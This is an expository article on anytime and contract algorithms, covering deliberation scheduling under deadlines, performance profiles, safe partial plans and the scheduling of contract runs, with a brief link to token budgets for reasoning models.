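# Anytime Algorithms and Learned Models: Usable Answers Under a Deadline

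## The problem of acting before a computation finishes

A user can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment and still get an answer, which should be better the longer the algorithm has run. Most programs give a usable answer only when they finish. A program that adds up a year of accounts, for example, has a useless number halfway through. This is a problem only when the answer is needed early, as with a robot or a self-driving car that may have to act before its calculation is complete.

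Dean and Boddy, then at Brown University, named these algorithms in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). They were studying how a machine should plan when the time available for planning varies between situations. Their main example is a stationary robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals behind a partition, so the robot first sees each object when the object clears the partition. The robot has to classify the object and react before it reaches the end of the belt, for instance by pushing a button that sends it into the right bin. Classification takes a lot of computation, and the longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to get the class right.

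The time available differs from object to object. The robot can devote its processor to an object that travels alone for the whole trip, but it has to divide the processor among four that arrive together. The factory may also speed up the belt when demand rises. The analysis must end sooner if the robot has to reach out and grasp the object than if it only has to push a button, which takes almost no time. To use its time well, the robot therefore needs to handle very short deadlines and also benefit from long ones.

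Computer scientists already had several ways to relax the demand for a perfect answer in a reasonable time. A reasonable time usually meant polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A Monte Carlo algorithm finishes in polynomial time and its answer is probably correct. A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer and probably finishes in polynomial time. An approximation algorithm finishes in polynomial time with an answer within a known factor of the best one. Dean and Boddy welcomed this "small concession to reality" but thought it did not solve their problem. A polynomial-time classifier that needs three seconds is no help if the object will be gone in two seconds.

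An anytime algorithm is meant to let a system suspend and resume it with negligible overhead, return some answer whenever the system ends it, and produce answers that improve in a well-behaved way over time. Operating systems already suspend and resume ordinary programs, so the name "anytime" refers to the last two properties.

Anytime algorithms existed long before the name. Newton's method, for example, finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess *x* and repeatedly replacing it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. From a first guess of 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, and the fourth step is correct to eleven decimal places. Someone who stops after the second step has a number accurate enough for cutting a plank. Dean and Boddy cited this kind of numerical approximation, along with search programs that can look a variable number of moves ahead, as evidence that many such algorithms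 existed.

### Interruptible and contract algorithms

A performance profile is a function that gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each running time. A more detailed profile gives the whole distribution of quality for each running time. The table below shows made-up profiles for three imaginary classifiers for the conveyor-belt robot. Quality here means the chance that the robot has the right class when time runs out.

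| Running time | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot algorithm, needs 4 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Contract algorithm, set to 3 s | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Interruptible algorithm | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The one-shot algorithm is the best of the three if every object allows four seconds. But if a third of the objects allow one second, a third allow two and a third allow four, it classifies only the last group and is right 33% of the time. The interruptible algorithm is right 50%, 75% and 94% of the time on the three groups, an average of 73%. Dean and Boddy's case for interruptible algorithms rests mainly on this kind of variation in the available time. They accepted that one-shot procedures do well when the time hardly varies and other events rarely compete for the processor, but they expected procedures that improve gradually to do better in the many natural problems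 where the time varies a lot.

The other two rows reflect a distinction from Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*. An interruptible algorithm is an anytime algorithm that does not need to know in advance when it will be stopped. A contract algorithm must be given its running time before it starts, and it may return nothing useful if stopped sooner. Researchers often call both "anytime", although a contract algorithm stopped a second early can fail the definition at the top of this section.

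Contract algorithms exist because they are often easier to write. A route planner that has exactly three seconds can choose a map resolution that it can search in that time, without computing rough routes first. This is why the contract algorithm beats the interruptible one at the three-second mark in the table. It does badly on the mixed belt only because its setting is wrong for most objects. If the robot knew each object's deadline beforehand and set the contract to match, the algorithm would do much better there. When the deadline is unknown, a programmer can still make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer contracts, though this takes extra time.

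AI safety researchers also use "interruptible" for a system that does not resist when people switch it off. This is a different property, because a program can allow its own shutdown and still have no answer when it stops.

### What a designer would want

Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, listed seven desirable properties:

- Measurable quality: someone can determine precisely how good an approximate answer is, if only afterwards, with the correct answer to hand.
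- Recognisable quality: the system can determine this while it runs, quickly and without knowing the correct answer.
- Monotonicity: the quality of the answer never falls as running time grows.
- Consistency: runs of the same length give answers of similar quality, so that a profile is a useful prediction.
- Diminishing returns: the early part of a run improves the answer more than the later part does.
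- Interruptibility: a user can stop the algorithm at any time and get some answer.
- Preemptability: a system can suspend the algorithm and resume it with little overhead.

Preemptability and diminishing returns matter most when several decisions share one processor, because a scheduler can then give more time to whichever decision will gain most from it. For a single decision, the difference between measurable and recognisable quality matters more than it may seem.

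Newton's method for the square root of 2 has recognisable quality, because squaring the current guess and comparing the result with 2 shows the size of the error without the true root. A program that looks for the shortest tour of fifty cities can compute which of two tours is shorter, but it usually cannot compute how far its current tour is from the shortest, because that length is unknown. The conveyor robot may not even be able to determine which of two labels is better. The quality of its label is measurable, since a person who picks the object up can see that "bottle" is wrong, but the robot has only its own estimate to go on.

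Recognisable quality makes monotonicity easy to achieve. A program that can score its answers can keep the best one so far and return that instead of the latest, so the quality of what it returns never falls. It only needs to rank answers correctly, so the tour program can do this too. Without a reliable ranking, a program can't tell which answer to keep, and a later answer may be worse than an earlier one.

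A performance profile is normally an average over many inputs, so it can rise even when extra computation makes some answers worse. Suppose an extra second of analysis corrects the labels on ten objects in a hundred and spoils the labels on four. The average rises by six percentage points, but four objects that would have been sorted correctly go into the wrong bin.

### Three guarantees about a partial answer

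When someone stops an algorithm early and uses what it returns, there are three different things they might want a guarantee of.

One guarantee is that an answer exists and is well formed, such as a label that the sorting machine accepts or a route without gaps. This guarantee comes from the way the program is built, and on its own it is easy to provide. Dean and Boddy note that one can treat a one-shot procedure as returning the "null reaction" (doing nothing) until its fixed time is up. Any algorithm can have an answer ready in this sense, but in their model the null reaction is worth zero.

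Another possible guarantee is a minimum quality for the answer. For example, the tour is at most twice as long as the shortest one, or the label is right at least nine times in ten. The tour guarantee would hold for every input, so it needs a proof. The label guarantee is about an average, so measurements can support it, but only to the extent that the test objects resemble the ones that later come down the belt.

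The remaining guarantee is that acting on the answer breaks no safety constraint. This depends on facts about the world outside the program, such as how fast a car can brake. A program can return an answer that is very good by its own measure but still unsafe to act on.

*Safe Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Petti and Fraichard, 2005) gives a typical case, planning the motion of a car-like robot among moving obstacles. Because the surroundings change, the planner has only a limited time for each decision (one second in their implementation), and in most real situations that is too short to compute a complete motion to the goal. The planner has what Petti and Fraichard call "an anytime flavor", meaning that it returns the best partial motion it has found when the time is up. They then ask what happens if that partial motion ends with the car in front of a wall at high speed.

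Suppose a car must stop just before a wall at the end of a narrow, 200-metre street. When time runs out, the planner has a motion that covers the first 180 metres and ends with the car travelling at 20 metres per second. The car can drive this motion without hitting anything, and it covers 90% of the distance, which would satisfy a requirement of at least 80%. But at the end of it, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, and only 20 remain. It will hit the wall at about 32 kilometres per hour, whatever the planner produces in the next cycle.

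That plan ends in an inevitable collision state, from which every possible sequence of controls eventually leads to a collision. Petti and Fraichard accept only partial motions that avoid such states. This is a separate check that needs its own inputs, including the car's dynamics and a prediction of where the obstacles will go. More planning time does not replace it, because a longer search that scores plans by distance covered could well return a plan that covers 185 metres at the same speed, which is worse.

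Their setting also shows why the null reaction is not a general remedy. On the conveyor belt, doing nothing leaves an object unsorted. Among moving obstacles, a robot cannot always stand still safely, since something may run into it. For each setting, a designer has to find and justify a safe fallback, which is an action already known to satisfy the safety constraints.

### Reasoning models and their budgets

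The same questions now come up for language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before its answer. This reasoning can take from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI's developer guide. A thinking budget limits the reasoning, so it works like a deadline measured in tokens instead of seconds. According to Google's *ThinkingConfig interface*, the budget is an upper limit on the tokens a model can use for internal thinking, and a higher one may improve answers to complex tasks but can take longer and cost more money.

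Developers have also introduced looser controls. Google's "thinking level" setting works only with Gemini 3 and later models. According to *Steering thinking*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, users choose an effort level instead of setting a thinking budget. Anthropic's *Effort* describes this level as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Users also set a separate hard cap on the combined tokens for thinking and the answer. This cap applies to a single request, and an agent that calls tools may make many requests in one turn, so the cap does not limit the total tokens used in the turn.

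A reasoning model under a hard token cap is not an interruptible algorithm. OpenAI warns that a response can reach its token limit before producing any visible output, so the user pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. The company recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. It also suggests asking the model for a short preamble when users are waiting, which puts text on the screen sooner but doesn't answer the question. Dean and Boddy could guarantee that an answer existed by letting the robot do nothing, but with these models even that guarantee depends on how many tokens the developer has reserved.

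## Dean and Boddy: scheduling deliberation among deadlines

When several objects are on the conveyor belt at once, the robot has to decide which one to analyse next. Dean and Boddy used the term deliberation scheduling for the problem of dividing limited computing time among decisions with deadlines. Even with good anytime algorithms, the robot can spend its time on the wrong object. Much of Dean and Boddy's 1988 paper sets out a simple rule for dividing the time and the assumptions under which no other division does better.

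### The model

The model contains events that require a response, such as an object reaching the end of the belt, and observations that let the robot predict them, such as the same object clearing the partition. The response time of an event runs from the earliest observation that makes it predictable to the event itself. Within that time the robot has to predict the event, deliberate and react. Dean and Boddy assumed that prediction takes a fixed amount of time and subtracted it from the response time. They also assumed at first that reacting takes no time, as with the button, so the robot can deliberate until the deadline.

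Each pairing of an event and a reaction has a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. Doing nothing has utility zero. After the robot has deliberated about event *c* for δ seconds, its decision procedure returns a best guess at how to react, and μ(*c*, δ) is the utility of that guess. So μ is a performance profile with utility as the measure of quality. The robot has one processor for deliberation. To maximize total utility, it divides the processor's time among all the events it has predicted, and it recomputes this division whenever it predicts another event.

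Dean and Boddy sorted decision procedures into five classes by the shape of μ:

- Monotonic improvement: utility never falls as deliberation time grows. This class includes the other four.
- One-shot improvement: utility is zero until a fixed time τ and constant afterwards.
- Linear improvement with unbounded utility: utility is λδ, so every second adds the same amount, without limit.
- Piecewise linear improvement with bounded utility: utility rises at a constant rate until time τ and then stays level.
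- Diminishing returns: utility rises continuously and its slope never increases.

The shape determines how hard the scheduling is. With one-shot procedures, the robot has to choose which jobs to finish in the limited time, and the known exact method becomes slow when the job lengths are large. With linear procedures, the robot works on whichever pending event has the steepest slope. This maximises the total, but an event with a shallow slope gets no time while a steeper one is pending, so an optimal schedule doesn't guarantee the quality of any single answer.

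### The algorithm for diminishing returns

The linear and piecewise linear classes are special cases of diminishing returns, so one algorithm covers all three. It goes backwards from the last deadline:

1. Sort the events by deadline and take the stretch of time between the last two deadlines. Only the last event is still ahead in this stretch, so it gets all of it.
2. Move back to the stretch before that, in which two events are live, meaning that their deadlines have not passed.
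3. Cut this stretch into short slices. For each slice, find the slope of each live event's profile at the time already assigned to it, and give the slice to the event with the steepest slope.
4. Continue in the same way to the present, with one more live event in each earlier stretch.

Suppose event A is due at 4 seconds and has the profile 3√*t*, and event B is due at 10 seconds and has the profile 9√*t*. The slopes are 1.5/√*t* for A and 4.5/√*t* for B. With one-second slices, the algorithm runs like this:

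| Slice | A's slope | B's slope | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six slices from 4 s to 10 s | deadline passed | any | B |
| 0 s to 1 s | infinite | 1.84 | A |
| 1 s to 2 s | 1.50 | 1.84 | B |
| 2 s to 3 s | 1.50 | 1.70 | B |
| 3 s to 4 s | 1.50 | 1.59 | B |

A gets 1 second and B gets 9, for a total utility of 3 + 27 = 30. At this split both slopes are 1.5, so moving a little time from one event to the other would not raise the total.

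A should get only a little time, even though it is due first, because B is worth so much more. Dealing with the most urgent event first would mean spending the first 4 seconds on A and the remaining 6 on B, which gives 6 + 22 = 28. Ignoring A altogether gives slightly more, 28.5.

The backward order matters too. Suppose the scheduler started at the front and compared slopes without counting the six seconds that B will later have to itself. It would treat B as having received no deliberation time and would give A only 0.4 seconds. The total would be 29.8. The loss is small here, but the backward order avoids it by assigning the time that only B can use before dividing the time that both events can use.

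Dean and Boddy state that for any tolerance, some slice length brings the total within that tolerance of the best possible. A scheduler can also avoid slices by solving equations, which in the example means finding the two times that add up to 10 and make the slopes equal. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, describe a later version that assigns a whole segment at a time, for profiles made of straight segments. They report that its inventors proved it optimal in 1994.

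### Why the steepest slope is the right choice

Under this greedy rule, the robot takes the best slice available now and never revises the choice. Greedy rules often fail, but diminishing returns (concavity, in mathematical terms) prevent that here. If each slice given to an event is worth no more than the one before it, the robot never has to take poor slices to reach good ones.

Moving a slice from B to A would not improve the finished schedule. When B received the slice, B's slope was at least as steep as A's, and A's slope can only have fallen since then, so A would gain no more than B would lose. Slices after 4 seconds cannot move to A. No single move helps, and because the profiles are concave, no combination of moves helps either, apart from the small error that comes from treating the slope as constant within a slice.

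Operations researchers know this structure from other fields. In *A Decomposition Algorithm for Nested Resource Allocation Problems*, Vidal, Jaillet and Maculan (2014) study problems that limit the total resource for the first few activities, then for a larger group that includes them, and so on. Deadlines impose similar limits, since events due by 4 seconds can share at most 4 seconds, and events due by 10 seconds can share at most 10. Vidal and colleagues recall that adding one unit at a time wherever it increases the objective least, within the limits, reaches the optimum when the objective is convex, which corresponds to maximizing concave gains.

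Sometimes the diminishing returns follow from the scoring. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a greedy rule for dividing a fixed number of attempts among questions put to a language model. A question counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then after *k* attempts one more adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*k* to the expected score. For a question with *p* = 0.5, successive attempts add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The first attempt at a question with *p* = 0.1 adds 0.1. The rule therefore assigns three attempts to the easier question before assigning any to the harder one.

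Without concavity the problem becomes much harder. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a newspaper company that improves the routes of three truck fleets overnight. With five hours of computing, the company can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one fleet and two on another. With six hours it can save at most 4, by spending all six on the remaining fleet. A rule that adds an hour to the best five-hour plan cannot find this. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing time among such profiles is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, even when the company can predict every profile perfectly.

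They also point out that real algorithms often have a set-up phase with no improvement. A procedure that achieves nothing for two seconds and then improves rapidly has an initial slope of zero, so the steepest-slope rule may never give it a first time slice.

### What happens when a profile falls

Suppose B's profile rises as before for 6 seconds and then loses 2 points per second. The best plan is now to stop working on B after 6 seconds, when it is worth 22, and give A its full 4 seconds, worth 6, for a total of 28. A scheduler that still relies on the old profile uses the same total computing time but gives B 9 seconds. B's value falls to 16 over the last 3 of those seconds, so the total with A's 3 points is only 19.

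A scheduler with the correct profile finds the best plan, but partly by luck. B has exactly 6 seconds to itself between the two deadlines, and its profile slopes down after that, so the earlier slices all go to A. If B's decline started after 5 seconds instead, the rule would still give B a sixth second, because B is the only event whose deadline hasn't passed and the rule can't leave the processor idle. B would then end at 18.1 instead of 20.1.

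A scheduler can avoid this by treating idleness as a choice with a gain of zero. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such an option. Its greedy rule gives 16-token windows to whichever reasoning problem has the highest predicted gain in accuracy, and stops when no predicted gain is positive, even if part of the budget is left. This works as long as the profile is concave, meaning its slope keeps decreasing, even if it rises and then falls. If a profile dips and later recovers, the rule stops at the dip. An idle option also doesn't help a scheduler whose profile is wrong, as in the case that ended at 19.

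### The eight assumptions

Dean and Boddy listed what their analysis takes for granted, and said which parts they thought they could do without:

| Assumption | Their view of relaxing it |
|---|---|
| 1. Prediction takes a fixed time that the model can subtract | Possible for many realistic problems |
| 2. Events happen when the robot expects them | Possible for many realistic problems |
| 3. Each type of event has its own decision procedure | Possible for many realistic problems |
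| 4. Switching between procedures costs almost nothing | Possible for many realistic problems |
| 5. The total value is the sum of the separate utilities | Problematic |
| 6. Procedures with linear, piecewise linear or diminishing returns exist | They argue that many do |
| 7. Utility never falls with more deliberation | Possible in special cases |
| 8. Reacting takes almost no time | Possible in special cases |

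They offered their view of the first four "without further argument". Later work suggests that the change is not small for the second. In *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues (2019) adapted the backward algorithm to a planner that works on several partial plans, each with its own expiry time, and must complete at least one before it expires. The adapted algorithm succeeded in 78% of runs on average when the deadlines were known. With uncertain deadlines it succeeded in 41%, no better than picking a plan at random, while a different greedy rule reached 73%. Many of the test problems also lacked diminishing returns, but this was also true when the deadlines were known. According to Schut and Wooldridge, the 1994 work includes a separate procedure for uncertain event times.

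The fifth assumption means that coordinating the responses gains nothing. It fails if, for example, the robot could pick up two objects in one movement. The assumption also puts every consequence on a single scale. In *Approximation Algorithms for Planning and Control*, a companion paper, Boddy and Dean compare planning a route with driving the car, and remark that avoiding an accident is worth a slightly later arrival. A scheduler that adds up utilities can reflect this by giving accidents a very low utility, but it will still accept some risk of an accident if it gains enough utility elsewhere. Other researchers of the time, working on what they called imprecise computation, reserved a mandatory minimum of time for each job before dividing the rest.

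The model also ignores the time that scheduling itself takes, an assumption missing from the list. Dean and Boddy argued that their algorithm is simple enough for this time to be negligible if the robot has predicted relatively few events.

### Slow reactions and stale observations

Dean and Boddy gave two reasons why utility might fall as the robot thinks for longer. One is that reactions take time. If every reaction takes the same time, the robot subtracts that time from each deadline. If some take longer than others, the deadline for deciding depends on which reaction the robot currently believes is best. Suppose an object is due in 4 seconds, and after 3 seconds of analysis the robot changes its best reaction from pushing a button to a grasp that takes 2 seconds. The grasp is the better reaction, but the robot needed to start it a second ago and can no longer finish it in time.

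Dean and Boddy handle three special cases. When utility does not depend on how long the reaction takes, and the robot can estimate the reaction time accurately, the scheduler recomputes the division of thinking time whenever a new best guess moves a deadline. The same method works when utility depends only on the reaction time, if the resulting profile is well behaved. When only the sum of thinking time and acting time matters, the robot should stop thinking once another second of thought saves less than a second of action. They warned that outside such cases, slow reactions can make the problem "arbitrarily complex".

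The other reason is that observations go out of date. Suppose the robot has to take its sensor readings before it starts to deliberate, and then extrapolate from them to the moment of the event. Taking them earlier leaves more time to deliberate but means extrapolating further. Dean and Boddy made utility a function of both deliberation time and the age of the readings, and suggested a variant of the algorithm that uses the function's slope in each direction. They did not tackle the general problem of when to observe the world, which they considered far too complex.

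In both cases the loss comes from time passing, and the robot's reasoning does not get worse as it continues. Dean and Boddy did not analyse a procedure that finds a good reaction and then replaces it with a bad one because it kept computing.

### The robot courier

*Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) applies the approach to a robot that delivers parcels in Manhattan. The aim is to finish all the deliveries as soon as possible, counting any time the robot stands still to plan. Its two planning jobs are improving the order in which it visits the addresses and planning the path from one address to the next.

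Dean and Boddy measured both profiles in a simulated city, a grid in which each point has a 20% chance of being blocked. A leg that would take 100 seconds without obstacles takes about 300 seconds if the robot heads towards the address and works around obstacles, but an average of 107 if it follows a complete planned path. A partial path saves time in proportion to how much of it the robot has planned, so the profile is a straight line that levels off when the path is complete. Improving the order of the tour has diminishing returns. The algorithm repeatedly swaps pairs of links for shorter ones, and when it runs to the end, the tour is on average within 2% of the shortest.

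When the order is fixed, the scheduler works backwards from the last leg, much as the 1988 algorithm does. The robot can plan later legs while it travels along earlier ones without causing delay. Planning before the first leg delays the start, so it is worthwhile only if each second of planning saves more than a second of travel. The robot may also travel for stretches without planning, because it has already planned all the remaining legs.

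The choice of order complicates this, because the benefit of path planning depends on how long the legs are, and the robot learns that only after it has improved the order. The profile for ordering predicts only the total length of the new tour, so Boddy and Dean assumed that all its legs would be equally long. This let them feed the output of one profile into the other and choose the ordering time that minimises the expected total time. They also solved a version in which the robot plans paths to the first few addresses, sets off, and improves the order of the rest on the way. Mixing the two jobs freely would create exponentially many possible schedules.

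This example goes beyond a plain sum of independent utilities, but only because Dean and Boddy knew how to combine the profiles. The schedules are optimal for the expected times in this simulated city, and the actual trip may take longer. The scheduling is also simpler because, on the grid, a second of planning saves the same amount of travel on every leg. They noted that someone who needs a precise answer would probably use different algorithms. In his thesis *Solving Time-Dependent Problems*, Boddy (1991) concluded that optimal scheduling is likely to take a lot of computation for many problems once the model of the robot's decisions is reasonably complex. In his three test examples, a simplified model gave results only slightly worse than a fuller one.

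### Horvitz and the cost of delay

Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, had approached limited computation through medical decisions a year before the conveyor-belt paper. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) divides the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is the benefit of knowing more about the problem, such as the likely disease. The inference-related value reflects the burden that the computing itself places on the user, mainly through delay. The system should maximise the comprehensive value, which depends on both.

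Horvitz's example is a patient in intensive care whose breathing problems are changing quickly. A control system has to estimate the probability of a certain condition to decide on a costly treatment. One method, stochastic simulation, estimates the probability by repeated random sampling and becomes more precise the longer it runs. Because the patient is waiting, Horvitz multiplied the object-related value by a discount that starts at one and falls towards zero with time. The product rises, peaks and then falls, so the best moment to stop comes while the estimate is still improving.

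The best method also changes with the patient's condition. Horvitz compared simulation with a simplified model that keeps only the most important dependencies, and with a stored default rule that needs almost no computing. He drew curves without numbers, so this example uses made-up values. Suppose simulation is worth 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 after one, two and four minutes, before any discount for delay. The simplified model is worth 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 at the same times, and the default rule is worth 0.40 immediately. The table gives the highest discounted value that each can reach at those times.

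| Patient's condition | Delay halves the value every | Simulation | Simplified model | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 10 minutes | **0.68** | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Worsening | 3 minutes | 0.38 | **0.48** | 0.40 |
| Critical | 1 minute | 0.15 | 0.30 | **0.40** |

Horvitz wanted methods whose comprehensive value rises smoothly with computing time over some useful range, so that a small loss of time reduces the value only slightly. This is a weaker requirement than the seventh assumption above, since the value may decrease outside that range. He also wanted the system to choose the best of its available methods for the situation, which he called bounded optimality. Choosing takes time, and a system that also reasoned about how long to spend choosing could go on forever, so he expected designers to limit this reasoning. Dean and Boddy regarded his conclusions as entirely compatible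 with theirs, and noted that he made more use of probability and utility theory.

*Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 1989) describes a way to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a probability. The bounds only get tighter as the computation continues. If a doctor would treat at any probability above 20%, and the bounds are 35% and 60%, the system can stop, because more computing cannot change the decision.

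The default rule has no such guarantee. Horvitz chose it for the critical patient because it had the highest expected value when every minute mattered. A high expected value does not make the rule a safe fallback, since a treatment that is best on average may still harm a particular patient.

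## Contract algorithms, composed systems and the decision to stop

The events in Dean and Boddy's model compete for the processor, but the robot never uses its answer about one object as input to its work on another. In many larger systems, one module's output is another's input. For example, a vision program passes a map to a route planner, and the plan can only be as good as the map. Russell and Zilberstein wanted designers to build such systems from separate anytime modules and let a compiler work out how to divide the time between them. This naturally produces a contract algorithm, even when every module is interruptible.

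### Diagnosis and treatment

Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, gives the example of an automated repair system in which one module diagnoses the fault and a second uses the diagnosis to choose a treatment. The second module's output depends on the diagnosis as well as on running time, so it needs a conditional performance profile rather than an ordinary one. A conditional profile gives the expected output quality for each combination of input quality and running time.

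Suppose the two modules have these made-up profiles:

| Running time | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the diagnosis is right | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Chance that the treatment works, if the diagnosis is right | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If a treatment for the wrong fault never works, the conditional profile of the second module is its row in the table multiplied by the quality of the diagnosis. Two minutes on each module give 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.49. Comparing all the splits into whole minutes gives the best one for each total:

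| Total time | Diagnosis | Treatment | Chance of a working repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 1 min | 1 min | 0.20 |
| 3 min | 1 min | 2 min | 0.33 |
| 4 min | 2 min | 2 min | 0.49 |
| 5 min | 2 min | 3 min | 0.60 |
| 6 min | 3 min | 3 min | 0.68 |

The total running time must be set before the system starts, because it determines when to stop diagnosing. Given six minutes, the system spends the first three on diagnosis. If someone stops it then, it has a diagnosis that is right 85% of the time and no repair. If it had been given three minutes from the start, it would have had a 33% chance of a working repair.

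Zilberstein uses the term compilation for working out these splits in advance. With smooth profiles, a compiler can use calculus. In his example the two profiles are 1 − e^(−λ₁*t*) and 1 − e^(−λ₂*t*), and the quality of the whole is the sum of the two. Setting the slopes equal, as in Dean and Boddy's scheduling, gives the best time for the first module when the total is *t*:

*x* = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂*t*) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

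If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.5, a total of 4 minutes splits into about 1.8 for diagnosis and 2.2 for treatment. For a total of half a minute, the formula gives diagnosis 0.63 minutes, which exceeds the total, so the best split under this measure leaves no time for treatment. The product in the tables fits this case better than the sum, because a repair system can't repair anything without treatment. Adding the qualities makes sense when each module is useful alone.

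Zilberstein proved that finding the best split is NP-complete in general, which makes it hard for large programs, and he proposed a faster method called local compilation. It combines each module with the modules that feed it directly, treats the combination as one module with its own profile, and repeats this up to the final output. The result is optimal, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the program, if each result feeds only one module, the number of inputs to each module is limited, and a better input always leads to a better output. The first condition fails in cases such as when two modules use the same camera image, because time spent on the image benefits both and the compiler can't optimize them separately.

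He also describes a simulated robot with a vision module and a route planner. Vision quality is the probability of correctly classifying each position as free or blocked, and the planner has a separate curve for each level of vision quality. The planner took about 30% as long as a standard search and produced routes about 10% longer than the shortest one.

A compiled split of the available time relies on expected qualities, and an actual run may go better or worse. For example, a speech recogniser might first classify the speaker's accent, then propose possible sentences, and finally check which of them make linguistic sense. If the system can determine how good the first result is (recognisable quality) and has a compiled profile for each remaining part, it can divide the remaining time again between the other two stages.

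### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

Russell and Zilberstein's 1991 construction makes any contract algorithm interruptible. It runs the algorithm with a contract of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the last contract that finished.

The contracts up to length 2^*k* take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^*k* = 2^(*k*+1) − 1 seconds altogether. Suppose the interruption comes at time *T*, when the contract of length 2^*k* has finished and the next one has not. The next one would finish at 2^(*k*+2) − 1 seconds, so

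*T* < 2^(*k*+2) − 1 < 4 × 2^*k*.

The longest completed contract is therefore always longer than *T*/4. This holds for any interruption after the first second, before which there is no answer to return. The worst moments come just before a contract finishes:

| Longest completed contract | Finished at | Next one finishes at | Elapsed time ÷ contract, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | 3 s | 3 |
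| 2 s | 3 s | 7 s | 3.5 |
| 4 s | 7 s | 15 s | 3.75 |
| 8 s | 15 s | 31 s | 3.875 |

Researchers call the upper limit of this ratio the acceleration ratio, because a processor that many times faster would make up for the loss. The acceleration ratio for doubling is 4.

The proof concerns only running time, so it applies to every contract algorithm but doesn't guarantee quality. If longer contracts give better answers, the answer at time *T* is at least as good as the answer from a contract of length *T*/4, but it may be much worse than the answer from a contract of length *T*. Suppose the repair system runs contracts of 1, 2 and 4 minutes, and someone stops it after 6 minutes. The four-minute contract is unfinished, so the system returns the two-minute repair, which works 20% of the time. A six-minute contract would have worked 68% of the time. If longer contracts sometimes give worse answers,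 the last completed answer may not be the best so far.

The slowdown can be smaller than the worst case. Zilberstein reports that a diagnostic system became only about 2 times slower when Pos, the student who built it, made it interruptible this way.

### Whether a factor of 4 can be beaten

Contracts can grow by a factor other than two. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) gives the acceleration ratio for growth by a factor *a* as *a*²/(*a* − 1), which is 4 for *a* = 2 and 4.5 for both *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 3. The system spends too much time on repeated short runs if the contracts grow slowly, and waits too long for the next answer if they grow quickly.

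Irregular sequences do no better on one processor, and a short argument shows why. A contract no longer than an earlier one is useless, so assume that the lengths increase. Let *S*ᵢ be the total length of the first *i* contracts, so that contract *i* has length *S*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ₋₁. Suppose that some schedule has a ratio *r* below 4. Just before contract *i* + 1 finishes, the elapsed time is almost *S*ᵢ₊₁, so

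*S*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *r*(*S*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ₋₁).

Let *g* be the factor *S*ᵢ/*S*ᵢ₋₁ by which the total has just grown. Dividing both sides by *S*ᵢ shows that the next growth factor is at most *r*(1 − 1/*g*). The next factor is therefore smaller than *g* by at least (*g*² − *rg* + *r*)/*g*, which is positive for every *g* ≥ 1 when *r* is below 4. So the growth factor falls by at least some fixed amount at every step and must eventually drop below 1. This is impossible, because the total running time cannot shrink as the system runs more contracts.

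With several processors the ratio improves, because one processor can finish a short contract while another works on a long one. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, settled the general case of *m* processors and *n* problems, where the user may ask about any of the problems at the interruption. The best possible ratio is

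(*n*/*m*) × ((*m* + *n*)/*n*)^((*m* + *n*)/*m*).

For one problem, the ratio is 4 on one processor, about 2.60 on two and 2.12 on three. For two problems on one processor, it is 6.75. Each ratio is measured against a single processor that is given the deadline and the right problem in advance. Other researchers had already found schedules with these ratios, but had proved them optimal only among schedules that take the problems and processors in strict rotation. López-Ortiz and colleagues proved them optimal without that restriction.

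These worst-case ratios assume that the interruption comes at the least convenient moment. If the interruption is equally likely to come at any moment in a long period, their formula gives an average ratio of 3 for doubling. Growth by a factor of about 2.41 instead lowers the average to 2.91 but raises the worst case to 4.12.

A system can also choose its contract lengths at random. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (Angelopoulos and Simon, 2025) discusses an equivalent problem in which a player makes increasing bids until one reaches an unknown target, and pays for all of them. Growing the bids by a factor of *e* from a random starting size lowers the expected ratio from 4 to *e*, about 2.72. The same schedule achieves this average for contracts at any deadline that doesn't depend on the random choice. An unlucky run can have a ratio of about 4.30, so randomising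 improves the average but makes the worst case worse.

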